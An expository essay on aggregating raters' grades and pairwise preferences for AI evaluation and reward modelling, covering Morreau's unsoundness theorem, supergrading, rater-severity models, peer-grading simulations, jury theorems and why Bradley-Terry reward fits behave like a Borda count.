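The "at least as high" clause is demanding because it also applies to ties. Suppose two answers get a B from every rater. A rule that ranks everything must place one of them at least as high as the other, and to be sound, it needs that answer's merit to be at least as high under every compatible set of estimates. But the first answer might average 61 and the second 79, or the reverse. So if two items can receive identical grades, no rule that ranks everything can be sound relative to plain averages, even when the raters share thresholds that everybody knows.

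### A sound rule for two raters

Morreau's example of a sound rule avoids this problem by comparing averages coarsely. Two raters share known thresholds of 20, 40, 60 and 80 between the grades F, D, C, B and A on a scale from 0 to 100, but they may use only A, C and F. If they agree, the item gets that grade, and if they disagree, it gets the grade halfway between theirs.

| Raters' grades | Combined grade | Possible average of their estimates |
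|---|---|---|
| A and A | A | 80 to 100 |
| A and C | B | 60 to 80 |
| C and C | C | 40 to 60 |
| A and F | C | 40 to 60 |
| C and F | D | 20 to 40 |
| F and F | F | 0 to 20 |

An A means an estimate of at least 80 but below 100, and a C means one of at least 40 but below 60, so the two estimates average at least 60 but below 80. The same calculation works in every row, so the combined grade is always the grade for the average estimate.

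This guarantee is weak because it preserves the order of the averages' grades, not the order of the averages themselves. A higher combined grade implies a higher average, but averages with the same grade can differ by almost 20 points. For example, two estimates of 81 give an A, and so do two estimates of 99.

The rule also assumes that neither rater ever perceives anything between 20 and 40 or between 60 and 80, where the right grade would be a D or a B. Suppose they do, and choose the nearest permitted grade by moving their thresholds to 30 and 70. An answer that one rater judges to be 70 and the other 31 gets an A and a C, which combine to a B. An answer that both judge to be 69 gets two Cs and ranks lower, although its average is 69 and the first answer's is 50.5.

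Ranking by the median does better if the target is also a median. If an odd number of raters share thresholds, it is sound relative to the grades of median estimates, and no grades have to be banned. When it ranks one output strictly above another, that result is also safe even if nobody knows the shared thresholds.

### A shared pass mark can still mislead

As on longer scales, coarseness alone can make pass/fail grades disagree with averages. Suppose two raters both pass an answer if they judge its quality to be at least 50 out of 100. The first judges X to be 99 and Y to be 51, and the second judges X to be 49 and Y to be 51. Y passes twice and X once, but X has the higher average, 74 to 51. The first rater's grades don't show X's 48-point lead, because both answers pass, but a 2-point deficit is enough for X to fail with the second rater. Unlike Jill, X isn't better on every reasonable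 measure, because Y has the higher minimum.

Even with more raters, an answer with more passes can have a lower average score. If k out of n raters pass an answer, its average can lie anywhere from 50k/n to just under 50 + 50k/n. With ten raters, an answer with nine passes can average as low as 45, while one with a single pass can average almost 55. The pass counts guarantee that one answer has a higher average than another only when every rater passes the first and fails the second.

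Those extremes require nine raters to pass an answer by the narrowest margin while the tenth gives it zero, which should be rare. When the difference in the number of passes is smaller, much less extreme estimates can make the count misleading. A pass count is most trustworthy when the raters' estimates of each answer are close together, or when it matters only whether an answer is acceptable, not by how much.

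### The unsoundness theorem

Morreau's main theorem covers the opposite extreme, where each rater could have any thresholds, independently of the others. The theorem applies to grading rules that compare every pair of items, rank one item above another whenever every rater gives it a higher grade, have no dictator, and give a result however the raters might order some set of at least three items. The merit function must satisfy Arrow's independence condition, which means that how it ranks two items depends only on the estimates of those two. No such grading rule is sound relative to any such merit function.

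Averages, medians, minimums and maximums all satisfy independence, so switching the target from one to another doesn't help. Switching to a grading rule that violates independence, such as the Borda count or grading on a curve, doesn't help either, because the theorem requires independence only of the merit function.

The proof shows that a sound rule would produce exactly the kind of rule that Arrow proved impossible:

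1. If a rater's thresholds could be anything, their grades reveal only how they rank the items. Somebody who judges three answers to be 70, 55 and 20 might grade them A, B and C, or A, C and F, or C, D and F. More generally, estimates that fit one set of grades also fit any other set that puts the items in the same order, once we move the thresholds.
2. Suppose a sound rule exists. It returns one ranking for each set of grades, and the merit function must match that ranking for all the estimates in the import. So all those estimates lead to the same collective ranking.
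3. We can now construct a rule that uses only the raters' rankings. Take any grades that express those rankings, then any estimates compatible with the grades, and apply the merit function. Step 2 means that the choice of estimates makes no difference, and step 1 means that the choice of grades makes none either.
4. The constructed rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. It inherits independence from the merit function and the rest from the grading rule and from soundness. Arrow proved that no such rule exists, so no sound rule exists.

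If raters can give ties, we can reach the same conclusion without Arrow's theorem. Suppose every rater gives X and Y the same grade, and the rule ranks X at least as high as Y. Soundness then requires the merit function to rank X at least as high as Y for all compatible estimates, including some in which every rater privately considers Y better. But with other thresholds, those same estimates would have led every rater to give Y the higher grade. The rule would then have to rank Y strictly above X, and so would the merit function, which contradicts the earlier requirement. This argument needs only two items and two grades, and it shows that much of the difficulty comes from requiring a guarantee about ties. We need Arrow's theorem for the harder case, where no rater ever gives two items the same grade.

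### Which assumptions matter

The theorem as Morreau states it does not cover pass/fail grading, because raters need at least three grades to express every possible order of three items. It covers a scale from 0 to 4, even with a thousand answers, as long as there are three answers that the raters could place in any order.

Arrow's framework does allow good rules when raters' preferences have only two levels. One is approval voting, which ranks options by how many people approve of them, and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes as a form of pass/fail grading. Maniquet and Mongin (2015), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, identify the properties that characterise approval voting for such preferences, and show that these properties are incompatible if the collective result can also have only two levels. A panel can therefore satisfy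 all of them by ranking answers by their number of passes, but not if it must sort the answers into "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

That escape is of limited use to evaluators, because raters who pass two answers usually don't think them equally good. If raters have finer estimates behind their grades, the argument from ties and the example with a pass mark of 50 both apply to pass/fail grading.

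We could instead require only that strict verdicts be correct, as Lyon and Morreau do in their examples. If we know nothing about thresholds, a strict verdict is sure to match the averages only when every rater gives one item a strictly higher grade. A single rater who ties the two items, or prefers the other one, might perceive the other as enormously better while everyone else perceives a tiny difference. A rule could rank only the pairs on which all the raters agree, but it could not combine those verdicts into a complete ranking. Suppose X passes with both raters, Y fails with both, and Z passes with one. X must rank above Y, so a complete ranking has to place Z strictly below X or strictly above Y, and neither verdict is sure to match the averages.

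The theorem also assumes that merit has no highest or lowest degree, and that there is always another degree between any two. Morreau concedes that this is psychologically unrealistic. The assumptions matter because step 1 needs room to move the thresholds. If raters perceived severity only in whole points, an A and a C from the same rater would show a difference of at least two points, because the B between them must cover at least one point. The grades would then contain slightly more information than a ranking. Morreau expects the theorem to hold if we assume only that there is room for all the grades between any two estimates a rater actually makes, and that no rater ever gives an item the most extreme estimate imaginable. With five grades and a rater who perceives dozens of levels of severity, the extra information seems too small to make a consistent ranking possible.

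Evaluators have the most control over the assumption that the raters' thresholds are completely unknown. Morreau mentions written definitions, typical examples, checklists and calibration sessions, in which raters compare how they would grade the same items, but he leaves open how much of this is enough. He expects sound rules to exist in some cases where thresholds differ in a known way, such as when one rater's B is always the other's C, though these rules might work only for a limited range of grades.

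Soundness may also be more than a panel needs. Lyon and Morreau call it "very demanding" and argue that a panel can perform well despite mismatched thresholds if serious mismatches are uncommon. An unsound rule can still be right nearly all the time, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that most rankings based on grades are wrong. Morreau wrote in 2016 that he knew of no study of how often differences in thresholds produce a false impression.

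Nobody can certify an aggregation rule by examining the rule alone. We can discover that majority voting can produce cycles, or that the Borda count is easy to manipulate, by working through the procedure. But whether averaging harm grades is sound depends on what the panel means by a 3, so a developer who changes the raters has to check again.

### Finer scales do not make raters comparable

Replacing a scale from 0 to 4 with one from 0 to 100 would make the scores less coarse, but it would not make one rater's numbers comparable with another's. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen considered individuals who report utilities, numbers that measure how much better one option is for them than another. He proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds with this extra information if each person's numbers have their own unit and zero point.

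Suppose one rater scores the harm of X and Y as 60 and 40, and another scores them as 30 and 40. X has the higher total, 90 to 80. If the second rater had used a unit 2.5 times smaller, the same opinions would have appeared as 75 and 100, and Y would have ranked higher, 140 to 135. The relative difference between the second rater's scores is the same either way, so without a way to compare the raters' units, we have no reason to prefer one ranking to the other.

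The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three kinds of comparison between people, each of which is enough to make all of Arrow's conditions satisfiable again:

| What people's scores have in common | Example of a rule that then works |
|---|---|
| Levels: one person's score can be higher or lower than another's | Rank options by the lowest score anyone gives them |
| Units: a gain of ten points means the same for everyone | Rank options by total score |
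| A zero point: everyone draws one line in the same place | Rank options by how few people fall below the line, with one fixed person to break ties |

Raters who share all their thresholds can compare levels as finely as the grades allow, so medians work for them. Raters who share only a pass mark have the common line in the last row. Averaging requires the units in the middle row, which shared thresholds do not supply, because two raters can agree on where every grade begins even if the grades are not equally wide.

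Morreau points out that the two theorems differ in practice because organisations routinely train people to use words in the same way, whereas it is unclear whether we could ever make different people's utilities comparable. A harm panel is therefore better placed than Sen's society, provided that someone trains the raters and checks whether the training worked.

### When different thresholds help

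Different thresholds can even be useful if the raters perceive the same underlying quality. In *Supergrading*, Morreau (2019) imagines three people judging the weight of oxen using only the words "heavy" and "light". Their thresholds for "heavy" are 500, 750 and 1,000 kilos. Each applies their own threshold accurately, so the person with the 750-kilo threshold calls an ox heavy exactly when it weighs at least 750 kilos.

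| Weight of the ox | Threshold 1,000 | Threshold 750 | Threshold 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,125 kilos | heavy | heavy | heavy |
| 875 kilos | light | heavy | heavy |
| 625 kilos | light | light | heavy |
| 375 kilos | light | light | light |

No grader can separate the four oxen into more than two groups, but together the graders rank all four correctly. Morreau calls each row of grades a supergrade. One supergrade is at least as high as another if every grader's grade in the first is at least as high as that grader's grade in the second.

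To use this method, we don't need to know the thresholds or even who is stricter. We only need to know the order of each grader's own labels, so one person could grade from 1 to 10 while another uses "small", "medium" and "large". Every distinct threshold adds a category. Three graders who score harm from 0 to 4 have four thresholds each, so they could separate up to 13 categories of severity if no two thresholds coincided, but only five if they all shared the same four thresholds.

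This doesn't contradict the unsoundness theorem, which allows raters to hold any opinions about the items. In the ox example, all the graders judge the weights correctly, so they never disagree about which of two oxen is heavier. The Jack and Jill example needed raters who differed in both thresholds and opinions, since Easy's scores favoured Jill and Measly's favoured Jack.

Morreau also shows that a group of weaker graders can beat a group of stronger ones. He compares the three ox graders with three people who can each reliably sort the four oxen into three weight classes, but who all confuse the two heaviest. Adding up the second group's judgements doesn't help because they all share this weakness, so they have only an even chance of picking the heaviest ox, while the first group always picks it. The result depends on the first group's members having different weaknesses, with each perceiving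 weights clearly around their own threshold.

An organiser could create that diversity deliberately. Readers grade videos of patients with ulcerative colitis as normal, mild, moderate or severe. Morreau suggests asking one reader only whether the disease is worse than normal, another whether it is worse than mild, and a third whether it is worse than moderate. He says experiments would have to determine whether this would be more accurate than existing methods. A harm scale from 0 to 4 would need four such questions, and each rater would have only one threshold to learn.

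The method's weakness is that a single error can change the ranking. If the grader with the 750-kilo threshold mistakenly calls the 625-kilo ox heavy, that ox gets the same supergrade as the 875-kilo ox and ranks above a 700-kilo ox that everybody graded correctly. If the grader with the 1,000-kilo threshold makes the mistake instead, the 625-kilo ox is heavy, light, heavy, while the 875-kilo ox is light, heavy, heavy. One grader then rates the first ox higher and another rates the second higher, so the supergrades don't order them. Such a conflict shows that at least one grader made a mistake, but not which one.

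On a panel with shared thresholds, the other raters could outvote the mistake, but with supergrading, each boundary between categories depends on one person. Morreau proposes assigning several people to each threshold and taking the median of their grades. If each grader independently had a 10% chance of error, a panel with one grader at each of the three thresholds would give an ox the correct supergrade about 73% of the time. Having three graders at each threshold would raise that to about 92%, but would require nine graders instead of three. Extra graders help only against errors, however. If raters order two answers differently because one values brevity and another completeness, their supergrades will conflict however many people share each threshold.

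## Probability models and simulations of grading panels

When nobody knows the raters' thresholds, no complete ranking of graded answers is certain to match the raters' estimates. A ranking can still be right more often than chance, but how often depends on how the raters err and which answers each rater sees.

### Better than a coin toss

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that scores from uncalibrated raters can contain usable information beyond each rater's own ranking, contrary to what many researchers have believed. In their example, there are two answers and two raters, and a coin toss decides which rater scores which answer. An opponent may choose the private scale each rater uses to convert quality into a score, however distorted, as long as each rater would score the better answer higher than the worse one. Neither rater sees both answers, so there are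 no rankings to use, and someone who ignored the scores would identify the better answer only half the time.

Picking the answer with the higher score may do no better. Suppose X has a quality of 6 and Y a quality of 4. The strict rater reports these numbers unchanged, and the lenient rater adds 3:

| Assignment | Score of X | Score of Y | X's lead | Chance that Wang and Shah's method picks X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
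| Strict rater scores X, lenient rater scores Y | 6 | 7 | −1 | 25% |
| Lenient rater scores X, strict rater scores Y | 9 | 4 | 5 | 92% |

The higher score identifies the better answer under only one of the two assignments. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule can guarantee a correct choice more than 50% of the time. A rule that picks the lower-scoring answer for some pair of scores is wrong at least half the time if the raters share a scale that produces exactly those scores.

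Their method therefore chooses at random, picking the higher-scoring answer with probability ½ + ½ × gap/(1 + gap), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. A gap of 1 gives 75% and a gap of 5 gives 92%. In the example, the method picks X 25% of the time under one assignment and 92% under the other, which averages to 58%.

This works for any pair of scales because, if X trails under one assignment, it must lead by a larger margin under the other. X's two possible leads add up to the strict rater's score difference between X and Y plus the lenient rater's, and both differences are positive because each rater would score the better answer higher. In the example, both differences are 2, and the leads of −1 and 5 add up to 4. The method relies more on large gaps than on small ones, so it gains more from the large lead than it loses from the small deficit.

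The advantage over guessing can be tiny. If the lenient rater added 1,000 points instead of 3, the method would pick X about 50.0001% of the time. The method also wastes information when the raters are well calibrated. In a simulation with qualities between 0 and 1, it made about 25% fewer errors than guessing when both raters were perfectly calibrated, and 9% fewer when one rater added 1 to every score. Picking the higher score would have made no errors in the first case and as many errors as guessing in the second.

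If half of a group of raters scores X and the other half scores Y, Wang and Shah can construct biases for which the mean and the median are both right only half the time, however large the group. For the mean, they give one rater a bias so large that the answer this rater scores always wins. Dividing the raters into pairs, applying the weighted coin to each pair and taking a majority vote still beats guessing.

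This is consistent with the unsoundness theorem, which concerns what a particular set of grades can establish with certainty. In the top row of the table, the method picks the wrong answer three times out of four, and nobody could detect this from the scores 6 and 7 alone. Wang and Shah's guarantee covers the average over both rows, so it depends on assigning the raters by coin toss. It would no longer hold if a developer always sent X to the strict rater. Wang and Shah also assume that both raters perceive the same quality, apart from random error, whereas Morreau allows raters to hold any opinions.

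Short scales weaken the result further, because a rater may give two unequal answers the same grade. The argument still works if at least one of the two raters would give the answers different grades. If both raters would tie them, the method is no better than guessing.

### A model with rater severity

To do much better than chance, we have to assume something about how raters differ. The many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s, gives each rater a single number for strictness:

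log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − item difficulty − rater severity − thresholdₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives grade k, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of that grade against the grade below it. Suppose a pass/fail criterion has a threshold of 0, the system a quality of 2, the prompt a difficulty of 0.5 and the rater a severity of 0.5. The right side is then 1, which means a 73% chance of a pass. A rater with a severity of 1.5 would pass the same answer 50% of the time.

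| Term | What it corrects | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Nothing; it is the number used to rank the systems | One number describes a system on every prompt and for every rater |
| Item difficulty | Some systems faced harder prompts | A hard prompt is equally hard for all systems |
| Rater severity | Some systems faced stricter raters | A rater is equally strict with every system, on every prompt and at every grade |
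| Thresholdₖ | The steps between grades are unequal | All raters space their grades in the same way |

In this basic model, a rater's severity shifts all of their thresholds by the same amount. The model therefore can't describe Mr Easy, whose B covers an unusually wide range, or a rater who avoids the end grades. Extended versions estimate separate thresholds for each rater, but this requires many more grades per rater.

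The model also assumes that the remaining errors are independent. Copies of one LLM judge break this assumption, which would make the model's results look far more certain than they should. Like standard reward modelling, the model treats disagreement over what makes a good answer as noise.

### Who grades what

Whether severity needs correcting depends on which raters score which answers. Suppose X and Y in the earlier example come from different AI systems. If both raters score both answers, X averages 7.5 and Y averages 5.5. The lenient rater's 3 extra points raise both averages by 1.5, so X still leads by the true difference of 2. If the strict rater scores only X and the lenient rater scores only Y, only Y gets the extra points, and it wins 7 to 6.

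In general, the uncrossed design reverses the order whenever the difference in severity exceeds the difference in quality. Collecting a thousand answers from each system would not help if the same rater always scored the same system, but having both raters score even one answer in common would. If the strict rater gave that answer 5 and the lenient rater gave it 8, we could estimate the difference in severity as 3, raise X's score from 6 to 9, and rank X first again.

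The cancellation is exact only if a rater's leniency can shift every score by the same amount. On a short scale, a lenient rater can't raise an answer that already deserves the top grade, so the same leniency may help one system more than another. Jack and Jill's grades were misleading even though the same markers graded both candidates.

Uncrossed designs are common where there is too much for every rater to read. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno, 2021) describes a student operations research competition with 58 papers and 63 judges, in which each judge read only three to five papers. The organisers had defined the scores in writing. A 7, for example, meant the minimum level for publication in three named journals. The judges still seemed to use the scale differently. Two of them ranked the same paper first among those they had read, but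 one gave it 9 for its contribution to the field and the other gave it 4.5.

We can't tell from those numbers alone whether the second judge was stricter or had read a weaker batch. A common fix is to subtract each rater's average score from that rater's scores, but this assumes that all batches are equally good, which is a poor assumption when each rater has only a few items. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who found reviewer normalisation "significantly harmful." Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno instead look for final scores that stay close to the judges' scores, with gaps between papers that stay close to the gaps in each judge's scores. A judge's constant offset cancels out of those gaps.

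Differences in prompt difficulty can distort rankings, just as differences between raters can. In *Informative Grading Requires Cross-Course Comparability*, Gans and Kominers (2026) study university grades, which combine a student's ability with the difficulty of the course. Suppose performance equals ability minus difficulty, and every course awards an A from 80, a B from 70, a C from 60 and a D from 50. A student with an ability of 90 gets a C in a course with a difficulty of 25 (90 − 25 = 65), while a student with an ability of 80 gets a B in a course with a difficulty of 5 (80 − 5 = 75). The weaker student gets the better grade even though all the graders use the same thresholds. Gans and Kominers show that such reversals are possible in this model whenever the gap in difficulty is wider than one grade.

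Random assignment helps because it stops difficulty from depending on ability. If each of these two students had an even chance of taking either course, the stronger student would get the better grade in three of the four combinations. If the stronger student always chose the hard course and the weaker one the easy course, the weaker student would get the better grade every time. An AI company would create the same problem if it compared its newest model's grades on the hardest prompts with an older model's grades on easier ones.

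Gans and Kominers prove that under random assignment, students with a higher grade have at least as high an average ability as students with a lower grade, provided that better performance is always stronger evidence of high ability. This condition fails in the example, where the stronger student can only get an A or a C and the weaker student only a B or a D, so a C is better evidence of ability than a B. The condition holds if difficulties and random errors each follow something like a bell curve, but it can fail when courses fall into two separate clusters, easy and hard.

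When an observer can see grades from several courses, the design matters more than the assignment. Gans and Kominers prove that, in the additive model, abilities and difficulties can be recovered up to a common constant if and only if the data are connected, meaning that a chain of shared courses and shared students links everyone. The same algebra applies to systems and raters, with a rater's severity in place of a course's difficulty. The proof assumes performance without noise. If grades are noisy and a link in the chain depends on a single shared answer, that answer's full error enters every comparison across the link.

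### When a common standard does harm

The Rasch model treats differences between raters as a nuisance to remove. Lyon and Morreau used a simulation to find out how much harm such differences do. Their panel had to pick the 10 most probable of 100 events. The true probabilities followed a normal distribution with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 points, cut off at 0 and 100%. Each member's private estimate was correct on average, with a typical error of 10 points. Members reported grades, the panel took the median grade of each event, and it selected events from the top, breaking ties at random. Lyon and Morreau varied the number of grades from 2 to 10 and compared three arrangements:

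- Symmetric consensus: all members use the same evenly spaced thresholds.
- Random interpretations: every member has different thresholds, placed at random.
- Random consensus: all members share one set of thresholds, placed at random.

Random consensus was generally the worst. The other two arrangements performed about equally well, although random interpretations did slightly better with three grades. With only two grades, however, random consensus beat symmetric consensus. A single shared threshold at 50% puts about half the events in the top grade, so the panel has to draw 10 from about 50, and even perfect estimates would find only about two of the right ones. A random threshold is sometimes high enough to be much more useful. Adding grades beyond about five helped very little.

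Lyon and Morreau suggest that members with different thresholds jointly make finer distinctions, but they say they have no full explanation. Finer distinctions explain why supergrading works, since it keeps every member's grade. They can't be the main reason when the panel takes the median, because the median of grades from a five-point scale is always one of the same five grades.

If we ignore errors, an odd-sized panel that takes the median grade gives an event at least a B exactly when most members' thresholds for a B are at or below the event's probability. The panel therefore behaves like one grader whose thresholds are the medians of the members' thresholds. With five grades and random interpretations, those medians tend towards 16, 39, 61 and 84, close to the symmetric 20, 40, 60 and 80. With three grades, the upper threshold tends towards 71 instead of 67, which is slightly better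 for finding the top 10. Under random consensus, the panel uses whichever thresholds it drew, without this averaging.

This benefit requires raters' thresholds to vary independently around a sensible middle. If most raters are too lenient, the median threshold will be too low. The result also depends on the items. When Lyon and Morreau used probabilities and error rates from a real forecasting project, symmetric consensus always did at least as well as random interpretations on average.

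Morreau and Lyon (2016), in *How common standards can diminish collective intelligence*, show how easily a common standard can go wrong. Three simulated physicians graded 30 possible disorders as low, medium or high in probability, and the group chose the disorder with the highest median grade. They compared random thresholds with three shared standards over 2,000 runs:

| Shared thresholds | Nearly all disorders unlikely | Several disorders likely |
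|---|---|---|
| 25% and 50% | Best | Worst, below random thresholds |
| 33% and 66% | In between | In between |
| 50% and 75% | Worst, below random thresholds | Best |

A standard works well if its thresholds lie where the leading candidates are. The evenly spaced standard came first only when Morreau and Lyon changed the task to 10 disorders with probabilities clustered around 50%. On a harm panel, if nearly all of a model's answers are mild, most of them will get a 0 under evenly spaced thresholds, however well the raters have learned the definitions. Calibration sessions should therefore use answers similar to those the panel has to separate.

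Both simulations assume unbiased, independent errors and a true probability for every event, so they don't cover raters who disagree over what counts as harmful. Lyon and Morreau say their results need testing on real panels.

### Ranking small batches

Asking raters to rank a few answers removes the effect of rater severity, because a strict rater and a lenient one can produce the same ranking. But an answer's rank then depends on which other answers it is compared with. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2014), in *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading*, studied this problem for large online courses in which students grade one another. Each student ranks k papers, and each paper goes to k students. In a batch of six, the top paper gets six points, the next gets five, and so on. The method then ranks all the papers by total points, which is a version of the Borda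 count.

They prove that if students make no mistakes and no two papers appear together in more than one batch, the expected share of pairs in the wrong order is at most a constant divided by k, regardless of how many students take the course. The constant in the proof is about 49, so the guarantee says nothing about batches of six. In simulations with about 1,000 students the method did far better than the guarantee:

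| Papers per student | Correct pairs, random batches | Correct pairs, closed groups grading the same papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.3% | 66.8% |
| 6 | 92.0% | 81.6% |
| 12 | 96.3% | 87.3% |

In a closed group, k students all rank the same k papers, so the best paper in a weak group earns as many points as the best paper in a strong one. Random batches reduce the effect of luck by comparing each paper with more competitors. Caragiannis and colleagues also divided the class into separate groups of 31 students, each of whom ranked six papers, so that every pair of papers in a group appeared together in exactly one student's batch. Even without comparisons linking the groups, this design ordered 92.1% of pairs correctly. The order of papers from different groups could not be certain, but random allocation had made the groups similar enough for their points to be comparable.

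Grading errors change which method is best. Caragiannis and colleagues simulated students who each had a 50% to 100% chance of ordering any two papers correctly. With eight papers per student, the points method ordered 94.2% of pairs correctly when graders were perfect and 88.3% when they were unreliable. Another method accepts the students' comparisons one at a time unless they contradict earlier ones. It ordered 97.2% of pairs correctly with perfect graders but 74.0% with unreliable ones, because an early mistake can block many correct comparisons.

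*How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?* (Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris, 2016) measured a more realistic error rate by having 136 students at a Greek university rank batches of six invented exam papers. Each batch had one correct order, however a grader weighted the questions. The students put the best paper first only 46% of the time. In simulated classes of 10,000 students who each graded six papers with this error pattern, the points method ordered 79.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 92.0% for graders who made no errors. These shares correspond to a Kendall's tau of about 0.59 and 0.84.

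Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that the points method is optimal for perfect graders, among rules that rank papers by the list of places they received. It was never exactly optimal for imperfect graders, but the best possible rule improved on it only slightly, from 79.6% to 80.1%. Some of the optimal rules are odd. Under one simulated error pattern, a paper with five first places and a fifth place ranks above one with five first places and a second place. A fifth place for such a strong paper probably comes from a careless grader, while a second place may well reflect a better competitor. An evaluator who ranked AI systems this way would have trouble defending the result to a company whose system dropped in the ranking because one rater put its answer second instead of fifth.

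All these figures assume that graders err independently and honestly, and that a correct order exists. The figures would be lower, by an unknown amount, if students deliberately ranked their strongest rivals last or if raters had different ideas of quality.

### Jury theorems

Condorcet gave the classic argument for adding more raters. If voters choose independently between two options and each is more likely than not to pick the right one, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101.

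Morreau has extended this idea from votes to grades. A simple version for the median applies Condorcet's argument separately at each boundary between grades. Suppose the correct grade for an answer is 2, and each rater gives the grades 0 to 4 with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 35%, 25% and 10%. A single rater is correct only 35% of the time. But 70% of grades are at least 2, and 65% are at most 2, so a large panel will almost certainly have a median of 2. The median is correct about 77% of the time with 11 independent raters, and more than 99% of the time with 101.

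Individual raters can therefore be wrong more often than right and have different thresholds, as long as their errors are independent and most of them don't err in the same direction. If 60% of grades were 3 or higher because most raters were too harsh about harm, adding raters would only make the panel more likely to give the wrong grade. Even a panel that always gave the right grade would tie all answers that deserve a 2, so once the panel is large enough, a finer scale or a direct comparison of the tied answers will improve the ranking more than extra raters.

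## Theorems on rankings built from pairwise preferences

Raters who only choose the better of two answers need no thresholds, so their severity has no effect, as when they rank small batches. But their choices don't show how good either answer is or how far apart the two are. A panel that compares ten replies to a dangerous request can establish which is the most harmful, but not whether the other nine are safe. When raters disagree, their votes don't reveal whether the minority cares more about the difference than the majority does.

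### Fitting scores to votes

The Bradley-Terry model converts votes into scores. If answer A has a score of r(A) and B has a score of r(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred over the other. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them, and no particular score can serve as a pass mark.

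To fit the scores, a developer gives each vote a penalty of log(1 + e^(loser's score − winner's score)) and looks for the scores with the lowest total penalty. The penalty is 0.31 if the winner's score leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1. A leaderboard needs only one score per AI model, whereas a reward model calculates a score from the text of the prompt and the answer, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen.

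With only two answers, A and B, the fitted scores reproduce the votes exactly. If 60% of raters prefer A, its fitted score is higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With three or more answers, one score per answer may not be enough to match the votes on every pair, in which case the fit only approximates them.

### Why the compromise is a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when votes depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who the rater is, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the average share of votes it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate score for each answer, with no limits on its value. It also adds a small penalty on large scores to ensure that a best fit exists.

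Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the result with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

| | Votes against red | Votes against green | Votes against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

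Red has the highest Borda count, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours. If we fit the Bradley-Terry model to these 15 votes, red gets a score of about 0.31, blue 0 and green −1.24. Red's predicted results then compare with its actual ones as follows:

| | Actual share of votes | Predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |
| Red against blue | 40% | 58% |
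| Average | 70% | 70% |

Both predictions are wrong, but the errors cancel. They also cancel for every other colour, because if a colour's predicted average were below its actual average, raising its score would reduce the total penalty. An answer's predicted chance of beating a randomly drawn answer rises with its score, and at the best fit it equals the actual share. Halpern and colleagues conclude that a higher score always goes with a higher Borda count.

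Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider red the wrong winner because a majority prefers blue. An argument for red is that nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers, which can mean fair compromises or bland ones. They also point out that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. That changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority. The winner then changes from red to blue, which has two wins to red's one.

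Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises applicants to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The fitted scores are therefore higher for answers that omit the grant, even though the information helps the poorer students far more than it bothers the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The Bradley-Terry fit does so if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. This condition is plausible when the deviations are careless mistakes, but not in the grant example, where they depend on income.

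They also tested reward models trained on a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on all the pairs scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness pairs. But the second model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so discarding half the votes wouldn't have solved the problem.

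### How other options change the order

If we remove green from the colour example, blue beats red by three votes to two. Adding green back puts red ahead, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, because red gains five votes against green and blue gains only three.

The ranking also depends on how often each option appears. Halpern and colleagues state the Borda result for answers drawn at unequal rates, weighting each opponent by how often it appears. In the colour example, blue ranks first once green appears less than half as often as each of the other two. Two developers who asked the same people about the same colours could therefore get different winners just by sampling the pairs differently.

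Near-copies are a particular problem with language models, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Suppose we add three more shades of red to the example, everyone is indifferent between the four reds, and a tie counts as half a vote for each side. Blue now gets 15 votes and each red gets 14.5, so adding the near-copies moves red out of first place. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, so that adding a near-copy barely changes the scores. It requires a measure of similarity, so somebody still has to decide, for example, whether a curt refusal and a polite one are the same answer.

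### When the model can't represent every ranking

Voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates and voters who rank all of them. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that reward modelling has unlimited options, that each rater sees only a few of them, that the raters may not represent the public, and that the model must score answers nobody has compared. The scores must therefore depend on features that answers share, so they cannot be set freely for each answer.

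Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, a linear reward model, which describes each answer by a list of numbers and scores it by a weighted sum of them. They tested two conditions:

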